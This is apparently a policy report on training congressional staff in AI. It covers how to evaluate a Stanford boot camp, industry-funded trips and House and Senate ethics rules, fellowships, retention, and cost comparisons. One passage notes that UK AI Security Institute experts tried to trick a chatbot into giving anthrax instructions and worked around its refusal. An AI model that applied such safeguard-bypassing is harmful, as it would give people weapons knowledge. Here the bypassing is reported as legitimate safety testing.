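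Researchers would have to keep testing people who change jobs. Aides tend to stay only a few years on Capitol Hill, so many would leave within the year, and the ones who stay may be those who found the material most useful. Testing only those who stay could therefore bias the results. For the same reason, researchers should count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, including winners who cancel their trip at the last minute.

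### How many people would it take?

One class is too small to detect anything but a very large effect. If n people in each group take the test, the smallest effect that the trial can reliably detect, in standard deviations (SD), is about

2.8 × √(2/n)

The square root is there because averages vary less in larger groups. An average over n people typically misses the true value by 1/√n of a standard deviation, and the difference between two such averages typically misses by √(2/n) of a standard deviation. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when the course has no effect, and 0.84, which gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the stated size.

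| People in each group | Smallest effect the trial can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8 SD |
| 63 | 0.5 SD |
| 100 | 0.4 SD |
| 175 | 0.3 SD |

Suppose the test has 20 questions and scores have an SD of 4. A trial with 25 people in each group could detect a gain of about three correct answers, and one with 100 in each group could detect a gain of between one and two. The far more demanding econometrics course in Pakistan raised exam scores by 0.5 to 0.8 SD, and a three-day course with one hour on risk will probably produce a smaller gain on that subject. A trial with 25 in each group would usually miss a useful gain of 0.4 SD, so finding no effect would not show that the boot camp had failed.

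Stanford could detect smaller effects with a small class by testing every rejected applicant. If 100 aides applied for 24 places, the trial would compare 24 trained people with 76 untrained ones, and the smallest detectable effect would be 2.8 × √(1/24 + 1/76), or about 0.66 SD. Stanford could also adjust for what people already knew, using their scores on the application test. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, which is plausible for a well-made test, the adjustment shrinks the smallest detectable effect by almost 30 percent, to about 0.47 SD. If a quarter of each group then missed the final test, it would rise to about 0.54 SD.

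Assigning whole offices also yields less independent evidence per person, because aides in the same office tend to know similar things. If every office had two aides in the trial and their scores had a correlation of 0.3, 100 aides would provide about as much evidence as 77 from separate offices. Accepting one applicant per office avoids this problem.

At 24 people a year, Stanford would need more than four years to train 100, and both AI and the course would change a good deal in that time. Several courses could reach that number sooner by holding lotteries in the same year and using the same test. Stanford, Meridian and Georgetown all teach congressional staff, and three or four classes together could approach 100 trained aides. The result would be an average across quite different courses, so it could not show which one was best. The General Services Administration could recruit far more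 people for a trial, since 14,000 people signed up for its 2024 series, but few of them are likely to be writing laws about frontier AI.

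## Who pays for the teaching, and does that slant it?

Universities, foundations, companies and campaign groups pay for much of the AI teaching that reaches Congress. Their interests show in the subjects they choose and the speakers they invite. Every fact in a course can be true while the choice of facts favors whoever paid for it, so an aide could do well on a test of those facts and still have a one-sided view of AI. However, there seems to be no published evidence that a sponsored AI course changed the text of a law.

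### What the ethics rules allow

Both chambers of Congress treat a trip paid for by an outside group as a gift. The House Committee on Ethics' *Travel Regulations* (2021) require an aide to apply at least 30 days before leaving and get the committee's written approval. The aide's boss must certify that the trip relates to the aide's job and won't look like using public office for private gain. Within 15 days of returning, the aide files the costs, the agenda, the invitation list and the names of those who went. A false statement to the committee can be a crime. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Regulations and Guidelines for Privately Sponsored Travel* (2025) also require written approval in advance but give travelers 30 days to report.

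Registered lobbyists and lobbying firms may not pay for a House trip. A company or association that employs lobbyists may pay, but only for a short trip.

| Who pays | House limit within the continental US | Senate limit within the US |
|---|---|---|
| Company or trade association that employs a lobbyist | One day of activity, usually with one night's lodging | One day |
| Charity that employs a lobbyist | Same as for a company | Three days |
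| Organization that employs no lobbyist | Four days, including travel | Three days |
| University | Four days, including travel | Three days if it is a charity |

The Senate limits come from a summary chart by the Senate Select Committee on Ethics.

The House rules also limit lobbyists' involvement. A lobbyist may not choose the guests, set the agenda or travel with the aides to or from the destination, but can meet the group there and join it for dinner. Universities are exempt from these limits.

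A sponsor has to name anyone who gave it money for the trip knowing that congressional staff might attend. It doesn't have to name its general donors, so the public can see who paid for the trip without learning who else funds the sponsor.

Teaching that involves no travel doesn't require a travel form. For example, Johns Hopkins University taught about 50 congressional staffers in Washington one Friday in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). Online courses and ControlAI's visits to lawmakers' offices also fall outside the travel rules.

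### Three days in Austin

The ITI Institute is an educational charity whose parent, the Information Technology Industry Council, is a trade association for technology companies. In May 2026 the institute took House aides to Austin, Texas, to see what it called the "American tech stack", from chip factories to finished products. According to its filing with the U.S. House of Representatives, the trip cost $1,774.31 per person: $1,121.95 for transportation, $422.90 for the hotel and $229.46 for meals. That is slightly more than Stanford spent on an aide in 2024.

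The institute invited 77 aides. Twelve accepted and ten went, though one of them skipped all of Wednesday, the busiest day. Three of the ten worked for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has a lot of influence over AI legislation.

The agenda has nearly 17 hours of sessions, counting meals with speakers. Google, Dell, Amazon, Applied Materials, Cisco, AMD and Samsung were among the hosts. Aides also spent an hour learning how a soccer stadium manages its electricity, and heard about automated ball and strike calls over lunch at a minor-league ballpark. The University of Texas had 85 minutes for tours of its supercomputers and robots. None of the session descriptions mentions losing control of AI or using it to build weapons. The closest is the description of a dinner at Cisco about securing the AI supply chain. No speaker came from a union, a consumer group or a regulator.

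House rules allow three days of sessions only if the sponsor is a university or employs no lobbyists, so the ethics committee must have accepted that the institute employs none. Its parent association lobbies Congress and could have offered only one day. A trade association can apparently offer the longer trip by running it through a separate charity.

### Did the trip shape a bill?

On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, connected the draft to the Austin trip and wrote that it came out four days after the trip. But the forms show that the aides flew home on May 28, seven days before the release.

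The headline's claim about who was drafting the bill is a bigger problem. Four other members joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. No aide to any of the six went to Austin. The institute invited two of Obernolte's aides, but neither is on the list of participants. It didn't invite anyone from Trahan's office. Committee lawyers who did go may have commented on the text, but the forms can't show that.

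A bill of that length takes more than a week to write, and much of this one predated the trip. It incorporates several earlier bipartisan bills, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). LawAI describes "months of intense negotiation", during which Obernolte looked for a Democrat who would accept a law overriding state AI rules. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

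The draft's contents don't clearly show the hosts' influence either. It would stop states from enacting new AI regulations for three years, which the trade association wanted and praised. But it would also make safety audits mandatory, and Shaw reports that the association and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards. Ted Lieu's legislative director went on the trip, yet the House Democrats' AI commission, which Lieu co-chairs, criticized the draft as inadequate. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

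The trip could more plausibly have influenced later changes to the draft. Obernolte and Trahan published it to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). A reporter could compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, and check whether the changes match what the Austin hosts had asked for. Even a close match would not show whether the request came up in Austin or in one of the companies' many other meetings with Congress, so the reporter would also need emails, notes or an account from someone who was there.

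### A political fundraising firm's AI trips

Another sponsor, the Innovative Future Collective, has closer ties to politics. A political fundraising firm whose clients include Senate Democrats set up the charity in December 2024, and it has taken congressional aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) found that 12 of the charity's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six lobbied for AI companies, such as OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

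The collective's Los Angeles trip in February 2026 cost $1,686 per person, according to a filing with the Clerk of the House (2026). Aides visited a drone manufacturer, Disney, Universal Studios and a data company, and tried on virtual-reality headsets. The hotel cost $299 a night, more than the government's standard rate. The collective justified the higher price by citing traffic, safety and the included breakfast.

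The form lists only the collective as paying for the trip. But the employee who briefed the aides at breakfast had the title "Director of Programming and Sponsor Engagement", which suggests that the collective has sponsors of its own. House rules don't require it to name sponsors who support its work in general. Moore's list of advisers shows whose views the collective hears, but it doesn't prove that any of them planned the trip. House rules would restrict such planning.

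### Google's course and Stanford's donors

The Bipartisan Policy Center openly named Google as the lead sponsor of AI 101. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sits on the center's President's Council. In the center's announcement, Walker said that everyone needs to make it easier "to learn about and use AI tools", which is also good for Google's business.

A company has little room to slant a definition of machine learning, especially with universities advising on the curriculum. A sponsor could have more influence over what is taught after the definitions. The announcement doesn't mention teaching how to check a developer's safety claims, perhaps because the course is for beginners. It would be more suspicious if a second course also left this out.

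The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid most of the cost of Stanford's boot camp in 2023, according to Best of AI, a site that summarizes news articles. According to the same site, Russell Wald, then HAI's policy director, told a reporter that his division took no corporate funding. Stanford's 2024 filing with the U.S. House of Representatives lists only the university as the payer. The foundation may have stopped paying by then, or its grant may have been too general to require listing.

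The organizers refused corporate money, but people with ties to industry still spoke at the program. The 2026 business panel consisted of the founder of Conviction, an AI investment firm, the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, and a senior director at Google DeepMind. The moderator's job at Stanford HAI includes managing the institute's research partnerships with industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at dinner on the second evening, and John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who chairs the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, spoke on the third. Some of the professors also had business ties. One of the two who taught the session on chips advises the chip manufacturer TSMC as its chief scientist.

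The aides also heard from people outside industry, including Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI developers accountable and has worked with civil rights groups, and Rob Reich, the former adviser to the government's AI Safety Institute. Stanford offered a much wider range of views than the Austin trip had. But Raji and Reich shared an hour-long afternoon panel on governance with a third speaker, while Huang and Hennessy had the evening slots, when people can stay and talk.

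### Donors who fear a catastrophe

Like companies, some philanthropic funders have strong views on AI. Best of AI lists "billionaire tech philanthropists" alongside technology companies among the groups trying to change how lawmakers understand it. The best known of the philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risk is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2023 Politico reported that its money was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices. Critics told Politico that this network was steering Washington toward speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

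The critics are right that time is limited, and 45 minutes spent teaching an aide about extinction leaves less for software that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. A donor with nothing to sell can also narrow a syllabus. For example, a donor convinced that AI could kill everyone may sincerely consider a lesson on copyright a waste of time.

But there is little sign that these funders have taken over the courses for congressional staff. Stanford's 2026 course had one session on risk, and the Austin trip had none. ControlAI's briefings are almost entirely about catastrophe, but the group tells lawmakers what it wants from them, so they can allow for its views. Calling the risks "speculative" is also less accurate than it was in 2023, because the word still fits predictions of human extinction but not the break-in at Hugging Face.

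### How a slant could enter

The best evidence of a slant is the choice of topics, because agendas are public and anyone can count the hours given to each topic. Technology companies hosted most of the Austin program, which was mostly about what their products can do. But corporate money doesn't fully explain the choice of topics, since Stanford's course apparently had none in 2023 and has also given little time to frontier AI risk. Universities tend to teach what their professors study, which at Stanford includes aircraft safety.

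Lists of speakers are almost as easy to check, but they don't show what anyone said. An executive might speak frankly about how a product fails, and a professor might avoid offending a company that funds their laboratory. The closest evidence that the choice of teachers can affect decisions comes from federal judges, whose rulings changed after they attended the donor-funded economics course. That evidence has weaknesses, and a three-day trip would probably have less effect than a two-week course.

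Relationships may matter most, but they leave the fewest records. Lieu's legislative director went on both the Los Angeles and Austin trips, about three months apart. Sponsors can therefore meet the same aide often, though this isn't evidence that anyone changed the aide's mind. An aide who needs to understand a clause by the end of the day will probably call someone familiar. If everyone the aide has met works for a technology company, the answer will come from a technology company. Researchers could test this by asking aides, before and six months after a trip, whom they would call about a given problem. If the trip added only company contacts to their lists, it would have narrowed the advice they get, even if every session was balanced.

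These trips have also become more common. LegiStorm reported in 2024 that privately financed travel related to AI had "significantly increased" since 2022.

### Should the companies teach at all?

Officials need to hear from the people who build AI. One lawyer for the Energy and Commerce Committee wrote on a travel form, filed with the Clerk of the House (2026), that the Austin trip would explain the uses of AI "from companies that work in this field". Outsiders can't supply all of that knowledge, because only a developer's employees know what the company's unpublished tests found. A tour of Samsung's factory also shows better than a slide could how hard it is to make chips.

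This is a good reason to invite engineers, but 11 of the 34 people on the final agenda in Austin had jobs in policy, government relations or public affairs. These included all four speakers from Google and its sister company Waymo, even though Google was the leading developer of frontier models among the hosts. AMD did better by sending its chief technology officer, since an aide can meet a company's policy staff in Washington any week.

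Companies are also poor judges of their own products' risks, or at least have reason to play those risks down to people who might regulate them. A panel could pair an engineer who built a model with an outside researcher who has tried to break it, and have both answer the same questions. The engineer could correct the researcher's technical mistakes, and the researcher could mention tests the model failed.

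Public money would free organizers from having to please a donor, and travel is cheap by government standards. At Stanford's 2024 cost per aide, Congress could fly 24 people to California and house and feed them for about $39,000. Paying the teachers would cost more. But public money doesn't guarantee independent teaching. Microsoft, for example, teaches House staff to use the Copilot chatbot it sells to the House. A public program also needs protection from the party in power, which could cut its budget for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding soon after a different party took control of Congress.

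Better disclosure would be easier to achieve. Stanford already publishes a booklet with its agenda and speakers' biographies, and the travel rules require the ITI Institute to disclose almost as much. Congress could require the same from anyone who offers its staff a course, whether in California, in Washington or online. It could also require the slides and the names of the organizer's largest donors. An aide could then see before signing up that, for example, a course on AI regulation has no speaker who favors regulating AI.

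## Is it better to train people in post or to place new ones?

A boot camp gives an existing aide three days of lessons on AI. A fellowship places a scientist or engineer in the office for about a year, and an outside funder usually pays. The boot camp costs far less per person, but the fellow knows far more about AI, so the choice depends on how much an aide can learn in three days and how long the aide and the fellow each stay.

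### Three fellowship programs

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has placed scientists in the US government as fellows since 1973. Its 2023–24 class included a "rapid response" group of six AI specialists for Congress, whose earlier employers included NASA, Stanford, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Two years later the society had 148 fellows, of whom 38 went to Congress and six belonged to the AI group, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). The AI group is now a regular track that scientists can apply for directly (Vanderbilt School of Medicine, *STPF Application Is Now Open*, 2025).

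TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed nearly 140 technologists with members and committees of both parties since 2015, according to Khan in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

| Program | Recent numbers | Length | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS AI group | 6 in 2025–26 | One year | $89,000 to $116,000 |
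| TechCongress | 15 in 2026 | 10 months (early career) or 12 months (mid-career) | $73,500 or $96,750 |
| Horizon | More than 80 since 2022 | One year, with a possible second term | $130,000, or $190,000 and up for senior fellows |

The AAAS pay range covers all its science fellows and comes from a grants directory, TheShareWay's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship*. Horizon's terms are for 2027 and come from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon's total comes from a job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. The table omits Horizon's junior fellows, who earn less and can work only at think tanks.

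Few of these people seem to work mainly on frontier AI risk. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes what each of the 15 fellows does, and nine of the descriptions mention AI, alongside subjects such as energy, jobs, semiconductors and surveillance. None mentions safety testing or loss of control, though "AI governance" could include both. AAAS says it recruited its AI group to help with privacy, intellectual property, employment and innovation. Placement therefore has much the same gap as Stanford's boot camp, although a fellow can change subjects when the office needs it.

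### A year in Senator Kelly's office

Kiri Wagstaff, the NASA computer scientist who advised Senator Mark Kelly, was in the first AI group. She interviewed with a panel on August 15, 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30. She had written research papers and funding proposals but had never written a bill.

Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI laws, asked Kelly which he preferred, and developed them with his legislative director, his general counsel and two aides. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have directed the Commerce Department to write a national strategy and run a public campaign on what AI can and can't do, where people come across it, and how to protect their data and avoid deception. Wagstaff compared it to the federal government's financial literacy campaigns.

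Kelly needed a Republican partner, ideally one on the Commerce Committee. Some offices turned Wagstaff down because Kelly did not sit on that committee or because they had already chosen another AI topic. One office asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Senator Mike Rounds eventually agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the bill on July 30, 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff arrived. In May 2025, after Wagstaff had left, Kelly, Rounds and two other senators combined it with a similar bill. The new version dropped the national strategy and provided no money, and it was still waiting for the Commerce Committee that July.

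One unpassed bill is an incomplete measure of what Wagstaff contributed in a year. Most bills fail, and much of Wagstaff's work, such as analyzing other people's bills and training colleagues, would not appear in a statute. A list of laws also won't show the benefit to an office of not sponsoring a badly designed bill.

Her year also shows the limits of technical knowledge. To find Rounds, she had to learn on the job which senators sat on which committee and what their offices wanted. Not every AI expert is an expert on frontier AI risk, either. Wagstaff's field was machine learning for space exploration, and the bill she describes in most detail was about public understanding of AI.

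### Hiring experts directly

A government can also employ experts directly. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts doing work that no short course could prepare an official to do. They tried to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax and, when it refused, turned to an algorithm of their own.

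British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition, which can be slow when AI companies want to hire the same people. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, let the institute use exceptions to the normal rules, with safeguards that include publishing the more senior appointments. The Commission has since extended the approach to other organizations, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*.

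The institute's experts have unusual access to decision-makers. Leung has advised the prime minister on AI, and in September 2026 became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's leaders also wrote the letter that preceded Andy Burnham's November warning. A congressional fellow, by contrast, usually has to persuade an aide, then a member, then other members' offices.

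Being inside government brings its own pressures. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute needs good relations with developers to test their models early, so it has reason to be careful about what it says in public. A legislator's own adviser has less need to keep the companies happy.

### How long do people stay?

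Fellowship programs advertise how many of their alumni stay in government, but they count different things. Horizon says over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in "policy and government", which can include think tanks. TechCongress says in a recruitment notice that over two-thirds of its alumni stay in the public sector. TechCongress also reports that 30 of its 123 fellows, or 24 percent, had become full-time congressional staffers by mid-2025.

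Older retention figures are lower. Physics Today's *Congressional fellows bridge science and policy* reported that about a third of congressional science fellows had stayed in policy over the years. The researcher Sarah Schacht followed 438 people from three early technology fellowships. According to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*, 76 of them, or 17 percent, were still working in government two jobs after the fellowship, and about 20 percent had become government vendors within two years. Schacht relied largely on LinkedIn and public résumés and could not find a surprising number of former fellows there, so the true rates could be somewhat different.

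People who apply for a government fellowship probably want to work in government anyway, so even an accurate retention rate doesn't show what the fellowship achieved. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) compared fellows with finalists who did not become fellows. They tracked how each group's rate of government employment changed after the application, using data on 2,141 people from four American programs. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than comparable finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank over time but lasted at least eight years.

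That is a large effect if the two groups would otherwise have had similar careers, but they might not have, because selectors may favor the candidates who seem keenest on government. Fifty-seven percent of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterward. None of the four programs specializes in AI or in Congress. President Trump ended one of them, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, by executive order in February 2025, as Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025) reported.

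Pay may also push fellows out of Congress. A Horizon fellow earning $130,000 could face a large pay cut in an ordinary House job. The median House staffer earned $70,882 in 2025, according to LegiStorm's *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review* (2026).

Trained aides also leave. In yearly snapshots of House staff from 2006 to 2016, the Congressional Research Service found that legislative assistants had been in their posts for an average of 1.7 years, legislative directors for 2.3 years and chiefs of staff for 3.7 years. These figures understate how long people stay in Congress, because the count starts again with each promotion and leaves out time served after the snapshot. LegiStorm's 2025 turnover index, which gives more weight to higher-paid staff, was 0.29 for the Senate and 0.72 for the House.

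Many of those who leave go on to lobby Congress. LegiStorm's *Revolving Door in Congress* (2026) counts a record 866 members and staffers who became lobbyists in 2025. If a boot-camp graduate is among them, the course has trained a lobbyist for a private client.

The House also employs fewer people in the jobs where policy careers start. Awan reports in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that the number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and legislative aides fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Offices have filled some of the gap with interns, but only 13 percent of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or returned to it. Training interns in AI policy would therefore benefit their next employer more than Congress. Awan also told a House subcommittee that offices set pay and staffing year by year, with no shared understanding of why people leave (*Testimony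 of Omar Awan*, 2026).

### What does a month of expertise cost?

A simple formula puts the two routes on the same scale:

cost per month of expertise in office = program cost ÷ (people × months they remain in a relevant job)

The example below compares a boot camp like Stanford's with a mid-career TechCongress fellowship. The teaching cost is an assumption because Stanford doesn't publish its own, and several other figures are also assumptions.

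| Input | Three-day boot camp | One-year fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24 (Stanford's usual class) | 1 |
| Direct costs | $39,000 for travel, lodging and meals (at Stanford's 2024 cost per aide) | $108,350 for the stipend and the maximum benefits |
| Teaching, recruitment and administration | $150,000 (assumed) | $25,000 (assumed) |
| Months in a relevant job | 20 each (assumed, from House data) | 16.9 (partly assumed) |
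| Cost per month | $394 | $7,900 |

The fellowship's direct costs, taken from TechCongress's application page, are a $96,750 stipend, up to $5,100 a year toward health insurance, and up to $6,500 for relocation, first-month housing, official travel and work clothes.

The 20 months come from the snapshots of House staff. In a steady workforce, on average, a snapshot catches people halfway through their time in a job, so legislative assistants who have served 1.7 years can expect to serve about 1.7 more, or 20 months. The example assumes that boot-camp graduates are typical in this respect. In the example, a fellow serves 12 months, and the 24 percent who become congressional staffers serve about 20 more, for an average of 16.9 months per fellow.

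On these figures, a month with a fellow in the office costs 20 times as much as a month with a boot-camp graduate. Even if teaching cost three times the assumed amount, a month with a graduate would cost only about $1,020. Adding the aides' own pay for the three days would raise the total by about a tenth.

But the formula treats a boot-camp graduate as equal to someone with a PhD in machine learning. We can correct for this by assuming a graduate is worth some fraction of a fellow on AI questions and dividing the boot camp's monthly cost by that fraction. The fraction should reflect time as well as knowledge, since an aide who covers several other subjects has less time for AI each week. The boot camp also shouldn't be credited with what the aides would have learned anyway from the news, colleagues or other briefings.

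| Assumed value of a graduate compared with a fellow | Cost per month if they would have learned none of it anyway | Cost per month if they would have learned half of it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $1,970 | $3,940 |
| 10 percent | $3,940 | $7,880 |
| 5 percent | $7,880 | $15,750 |
| 2 percent | $19,700 | $39,400 |

Compared with the fellowship's $7,900, the boot camp is better value if a graduate is worth more than 5 percent as much as a fellow. That threshold rises to 10 percent if aides would have learned half the material without the boot camp.

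The fellow, too, might have ended up in Congress without the program. If that is true of everyone who stayed on, only the fellowship's own 12 months should count, and its cost rises to about $11,100 a month, which makes the boot camp compare slightly better. This calculation still assumes that the office would otherwise have had no AI expert during those 12 months, which is probably true of most offices.

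Knowledge of AI goes out of date, which counts against the boot camp more than the fellowship. A fellow reads about AI every week as part of the job, while an aide may not look at the subject again until a bill arrives. If a lesson loses half its value every year, 20 months of using it are worth about as much as 12 months with fresh knowledge. A graduate would then have to start out more than 8 percent as valuable as a fellow for the boot camp to be the better choice.

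How useful a trained aide is compared with an expert depends on the task. After three days, an aide can probably explain to a member what a language model is and which agency deals with it, and could easily be a fifth as useful as an expert on such questions. The aide might be almost no help in judging whether a test before release would reveal that a model can help build a weapon, because Stanford's course spends so little time on risk. The boot camp is better value for basic questions, and the fellowship is better for questions about risk.

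### Can 20 trained aides replace one expert?

A bigger problem with the calculation is that it adds up each person's knowledge, even though 20 aides who each know 5 percent of what an expert knows will mostly know the same 5 percent. They could all miss that a bill's shutdown rule doesn't cover downloaded models, a flaw that one expert reading the bill could catch in an afternoon. This is the best argument for placement, and it applies most strongly to frontier AI risk, where a few clauses about testing and model release matter a great deal and few people in Congress can judge them.

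But an expert can only help the offices that ask. AAAS and TechCongress together placed about 53 fellows in Congress in their latest classes, roughly one for every ten members, and most of the AAAS fellows were not AI specialists. Congressional offices want more experts than they can get, and Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. More money would pay for more fellows, but it could not quickly increase the number of people who understand frontier models and are willing to leave a well-paid job for a year.

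Courses for people in post can grow faster than programs that place new ones. Georgetown's McCourt School runs a course, which it also calls a fellowship, for people who already work for Congress and advise its members. Its two 2026 groups had 55 participants, about as many people in a year as AAAS and TechCongress together placed in Congress.

The best argument for training people in post is that it can reach far more offices than placing fellows can. Most of the people who handle an AI bill will never work with a fellow, but they will summarize it, recommend a vote and answer constituents' letters about it whether or not anyone trains them. A small improvement in how hundreds of offices do this could matter more than a large improvement in 15 of them, at least for bills whose main problems are easy to explain.

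### Trust and outside influence

A long-serving aide knows which arguments the member will listen to and which colleagues might help. An older survey, *Congressional Capacity Brief*, found that staffers who had spent more time in Congress knew more about its procedures and about important policy topics. Many TechCongress fellows arrive with no government experience. They get a three-week orientation before choosing an office. Khan describes the fellowship as "a master's in Congress", and part of the year does go into teaching the fellow.

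Placement is also more open to the charge that outsiders are buying influence. A boot camp gets its funder a few days of an aide's attention, while a fellowship pays for someone who may help write legislation for a year. In 2023, Politico criticized donors worried about catastrophic AI for funding fellows in congressional offices.

The programs have rules to limit funders' influence. TechCongress takes no corporate money, lets no funder supply more than a fifth of its budget, and gives funders no say in choosing fellows. It set out to recruit equal numbers for Democratic and Republican offices in 2026. Horizon pays its fellows, but their host offices direct their work. Such rules can stop a funder from instructing fellows, but they can't ensure that fellows hold a range of views. A funder can support a program whose applicants already share its concerns, and those who become fellows can be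 sincere and well informed but still unrepresentative of the field.

When government hires people directly, no outside organization pays them, but their past and future jobs can still create conflicts of interest. Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from companies whose models it tests. That experience makes them useful, but a skeptic might wonder how firmly they will challenge their former employers.

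The member's office has the best chance of noticing a slant in a fellow's advice, but only if somebody there knows enough to ask what other experts would say. An office with no other knowledge of AI has to accept the advice or ignore it.

### Using both

Two Senate offices have used both routes. Sydney Hess, one of the aides Wagstaff thanks for helping with the literacy bill, still worked for Kelly and was on Stanford's list for the August 2026 boot camp. In Rounds's office, Joel Burke, who runs the AI portfolio, was on the same list, and Kent Keil, a TechCongress fellow, worked on AI and other emerging technologies during the year.

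Training aides as well as placing fellows makes sense because a fellow's advice has to remain useful after the fellowship ends. Negotiators may change a bill's definition of a "frontier model" months after the expert who helped write it has left. A trained aide may not know the right definition, but can remember why the old one mattered and recognize that the change needs checking. The aide can then call a former fellow, or a current one in a friendly office.

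A fellow can also do some of the training. Suppose a fellow taught four colleagues enough to make each worth a tenth of an expert for the next 20 months. That would add eight expert months to the fellow's 16.9 and cut the cost per expert month from $7,900 to about $5,400. The figures for the four colleagues are guesses, but the lessons would take only a few hours of the fellow's time, and the fellow, working nearby, could repeat them whenever the technology changes.

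Legislatures could arrange this deliberately. Congress could place its few AI experts with the committees that write AI bills and send aides from members' offices to courses. Each expert could then set aside an hour a week for those aides' questions.

### Which route fits which problem

If a vote is a month away, it is too late to start a fellowship. People who applied to Horizon's main program by August 30, 2026, will start work around the summer of 2027. AAAS moved faster with Wagstaff, who was in Washington 15 days after her interview, but she then had to learn how the Senate works. Boot camps run on fixed dates, and Stanford holds its once a year. A member facing a vote needs a briefing on the bill and a call to an expert who already knows Congress. Past training helps if an aide learned enough from it to explain what to ask.

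A new regulator should start by hiring specialists. Its staff have to read companies' test results and spot what is missing, which a generalist can't learn in a few days. Linos and colleagues note that ordinary hiring takes the US federal government an average of 98 days, more than twice as long as it takes a typical private employer. A regulator with a deadline may therefore need exceptions to the usual hiring rules, like those the UK used. One-year fellows can fill gaps, but an investigation can easily outlast their terms. The regulator should also train experienced inspectors from other fields in its first year, so that they can keep the work going if an AI company hires the specialists away.

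A small state legislature can't afford an expert for each member, and some members have no full-time staff to train. It could instead teach a few interested legislators from each party. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) cites earlier findings that colleagues treat legislators with scientific training as trusted sources. Legislators may also stay longer than aides. LegiStorm counted 257 state legislators who left office in 2025 and early 2026, about 3.5 percent of all state legislators, though more will leave in years when most states hold elections.

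The whole legislature could share one adviser for questions that those legislators can't answer. An adviser who was paid as much as a TechCongress fellow would cost South Dakota about $1,270 for each of its 105 legislators, less than Stanford spent on one aide's trip to California. If the adviser worked for the legislature's nonpartisan research staff, both parties could call, and no outside donor would have to pay the salary.
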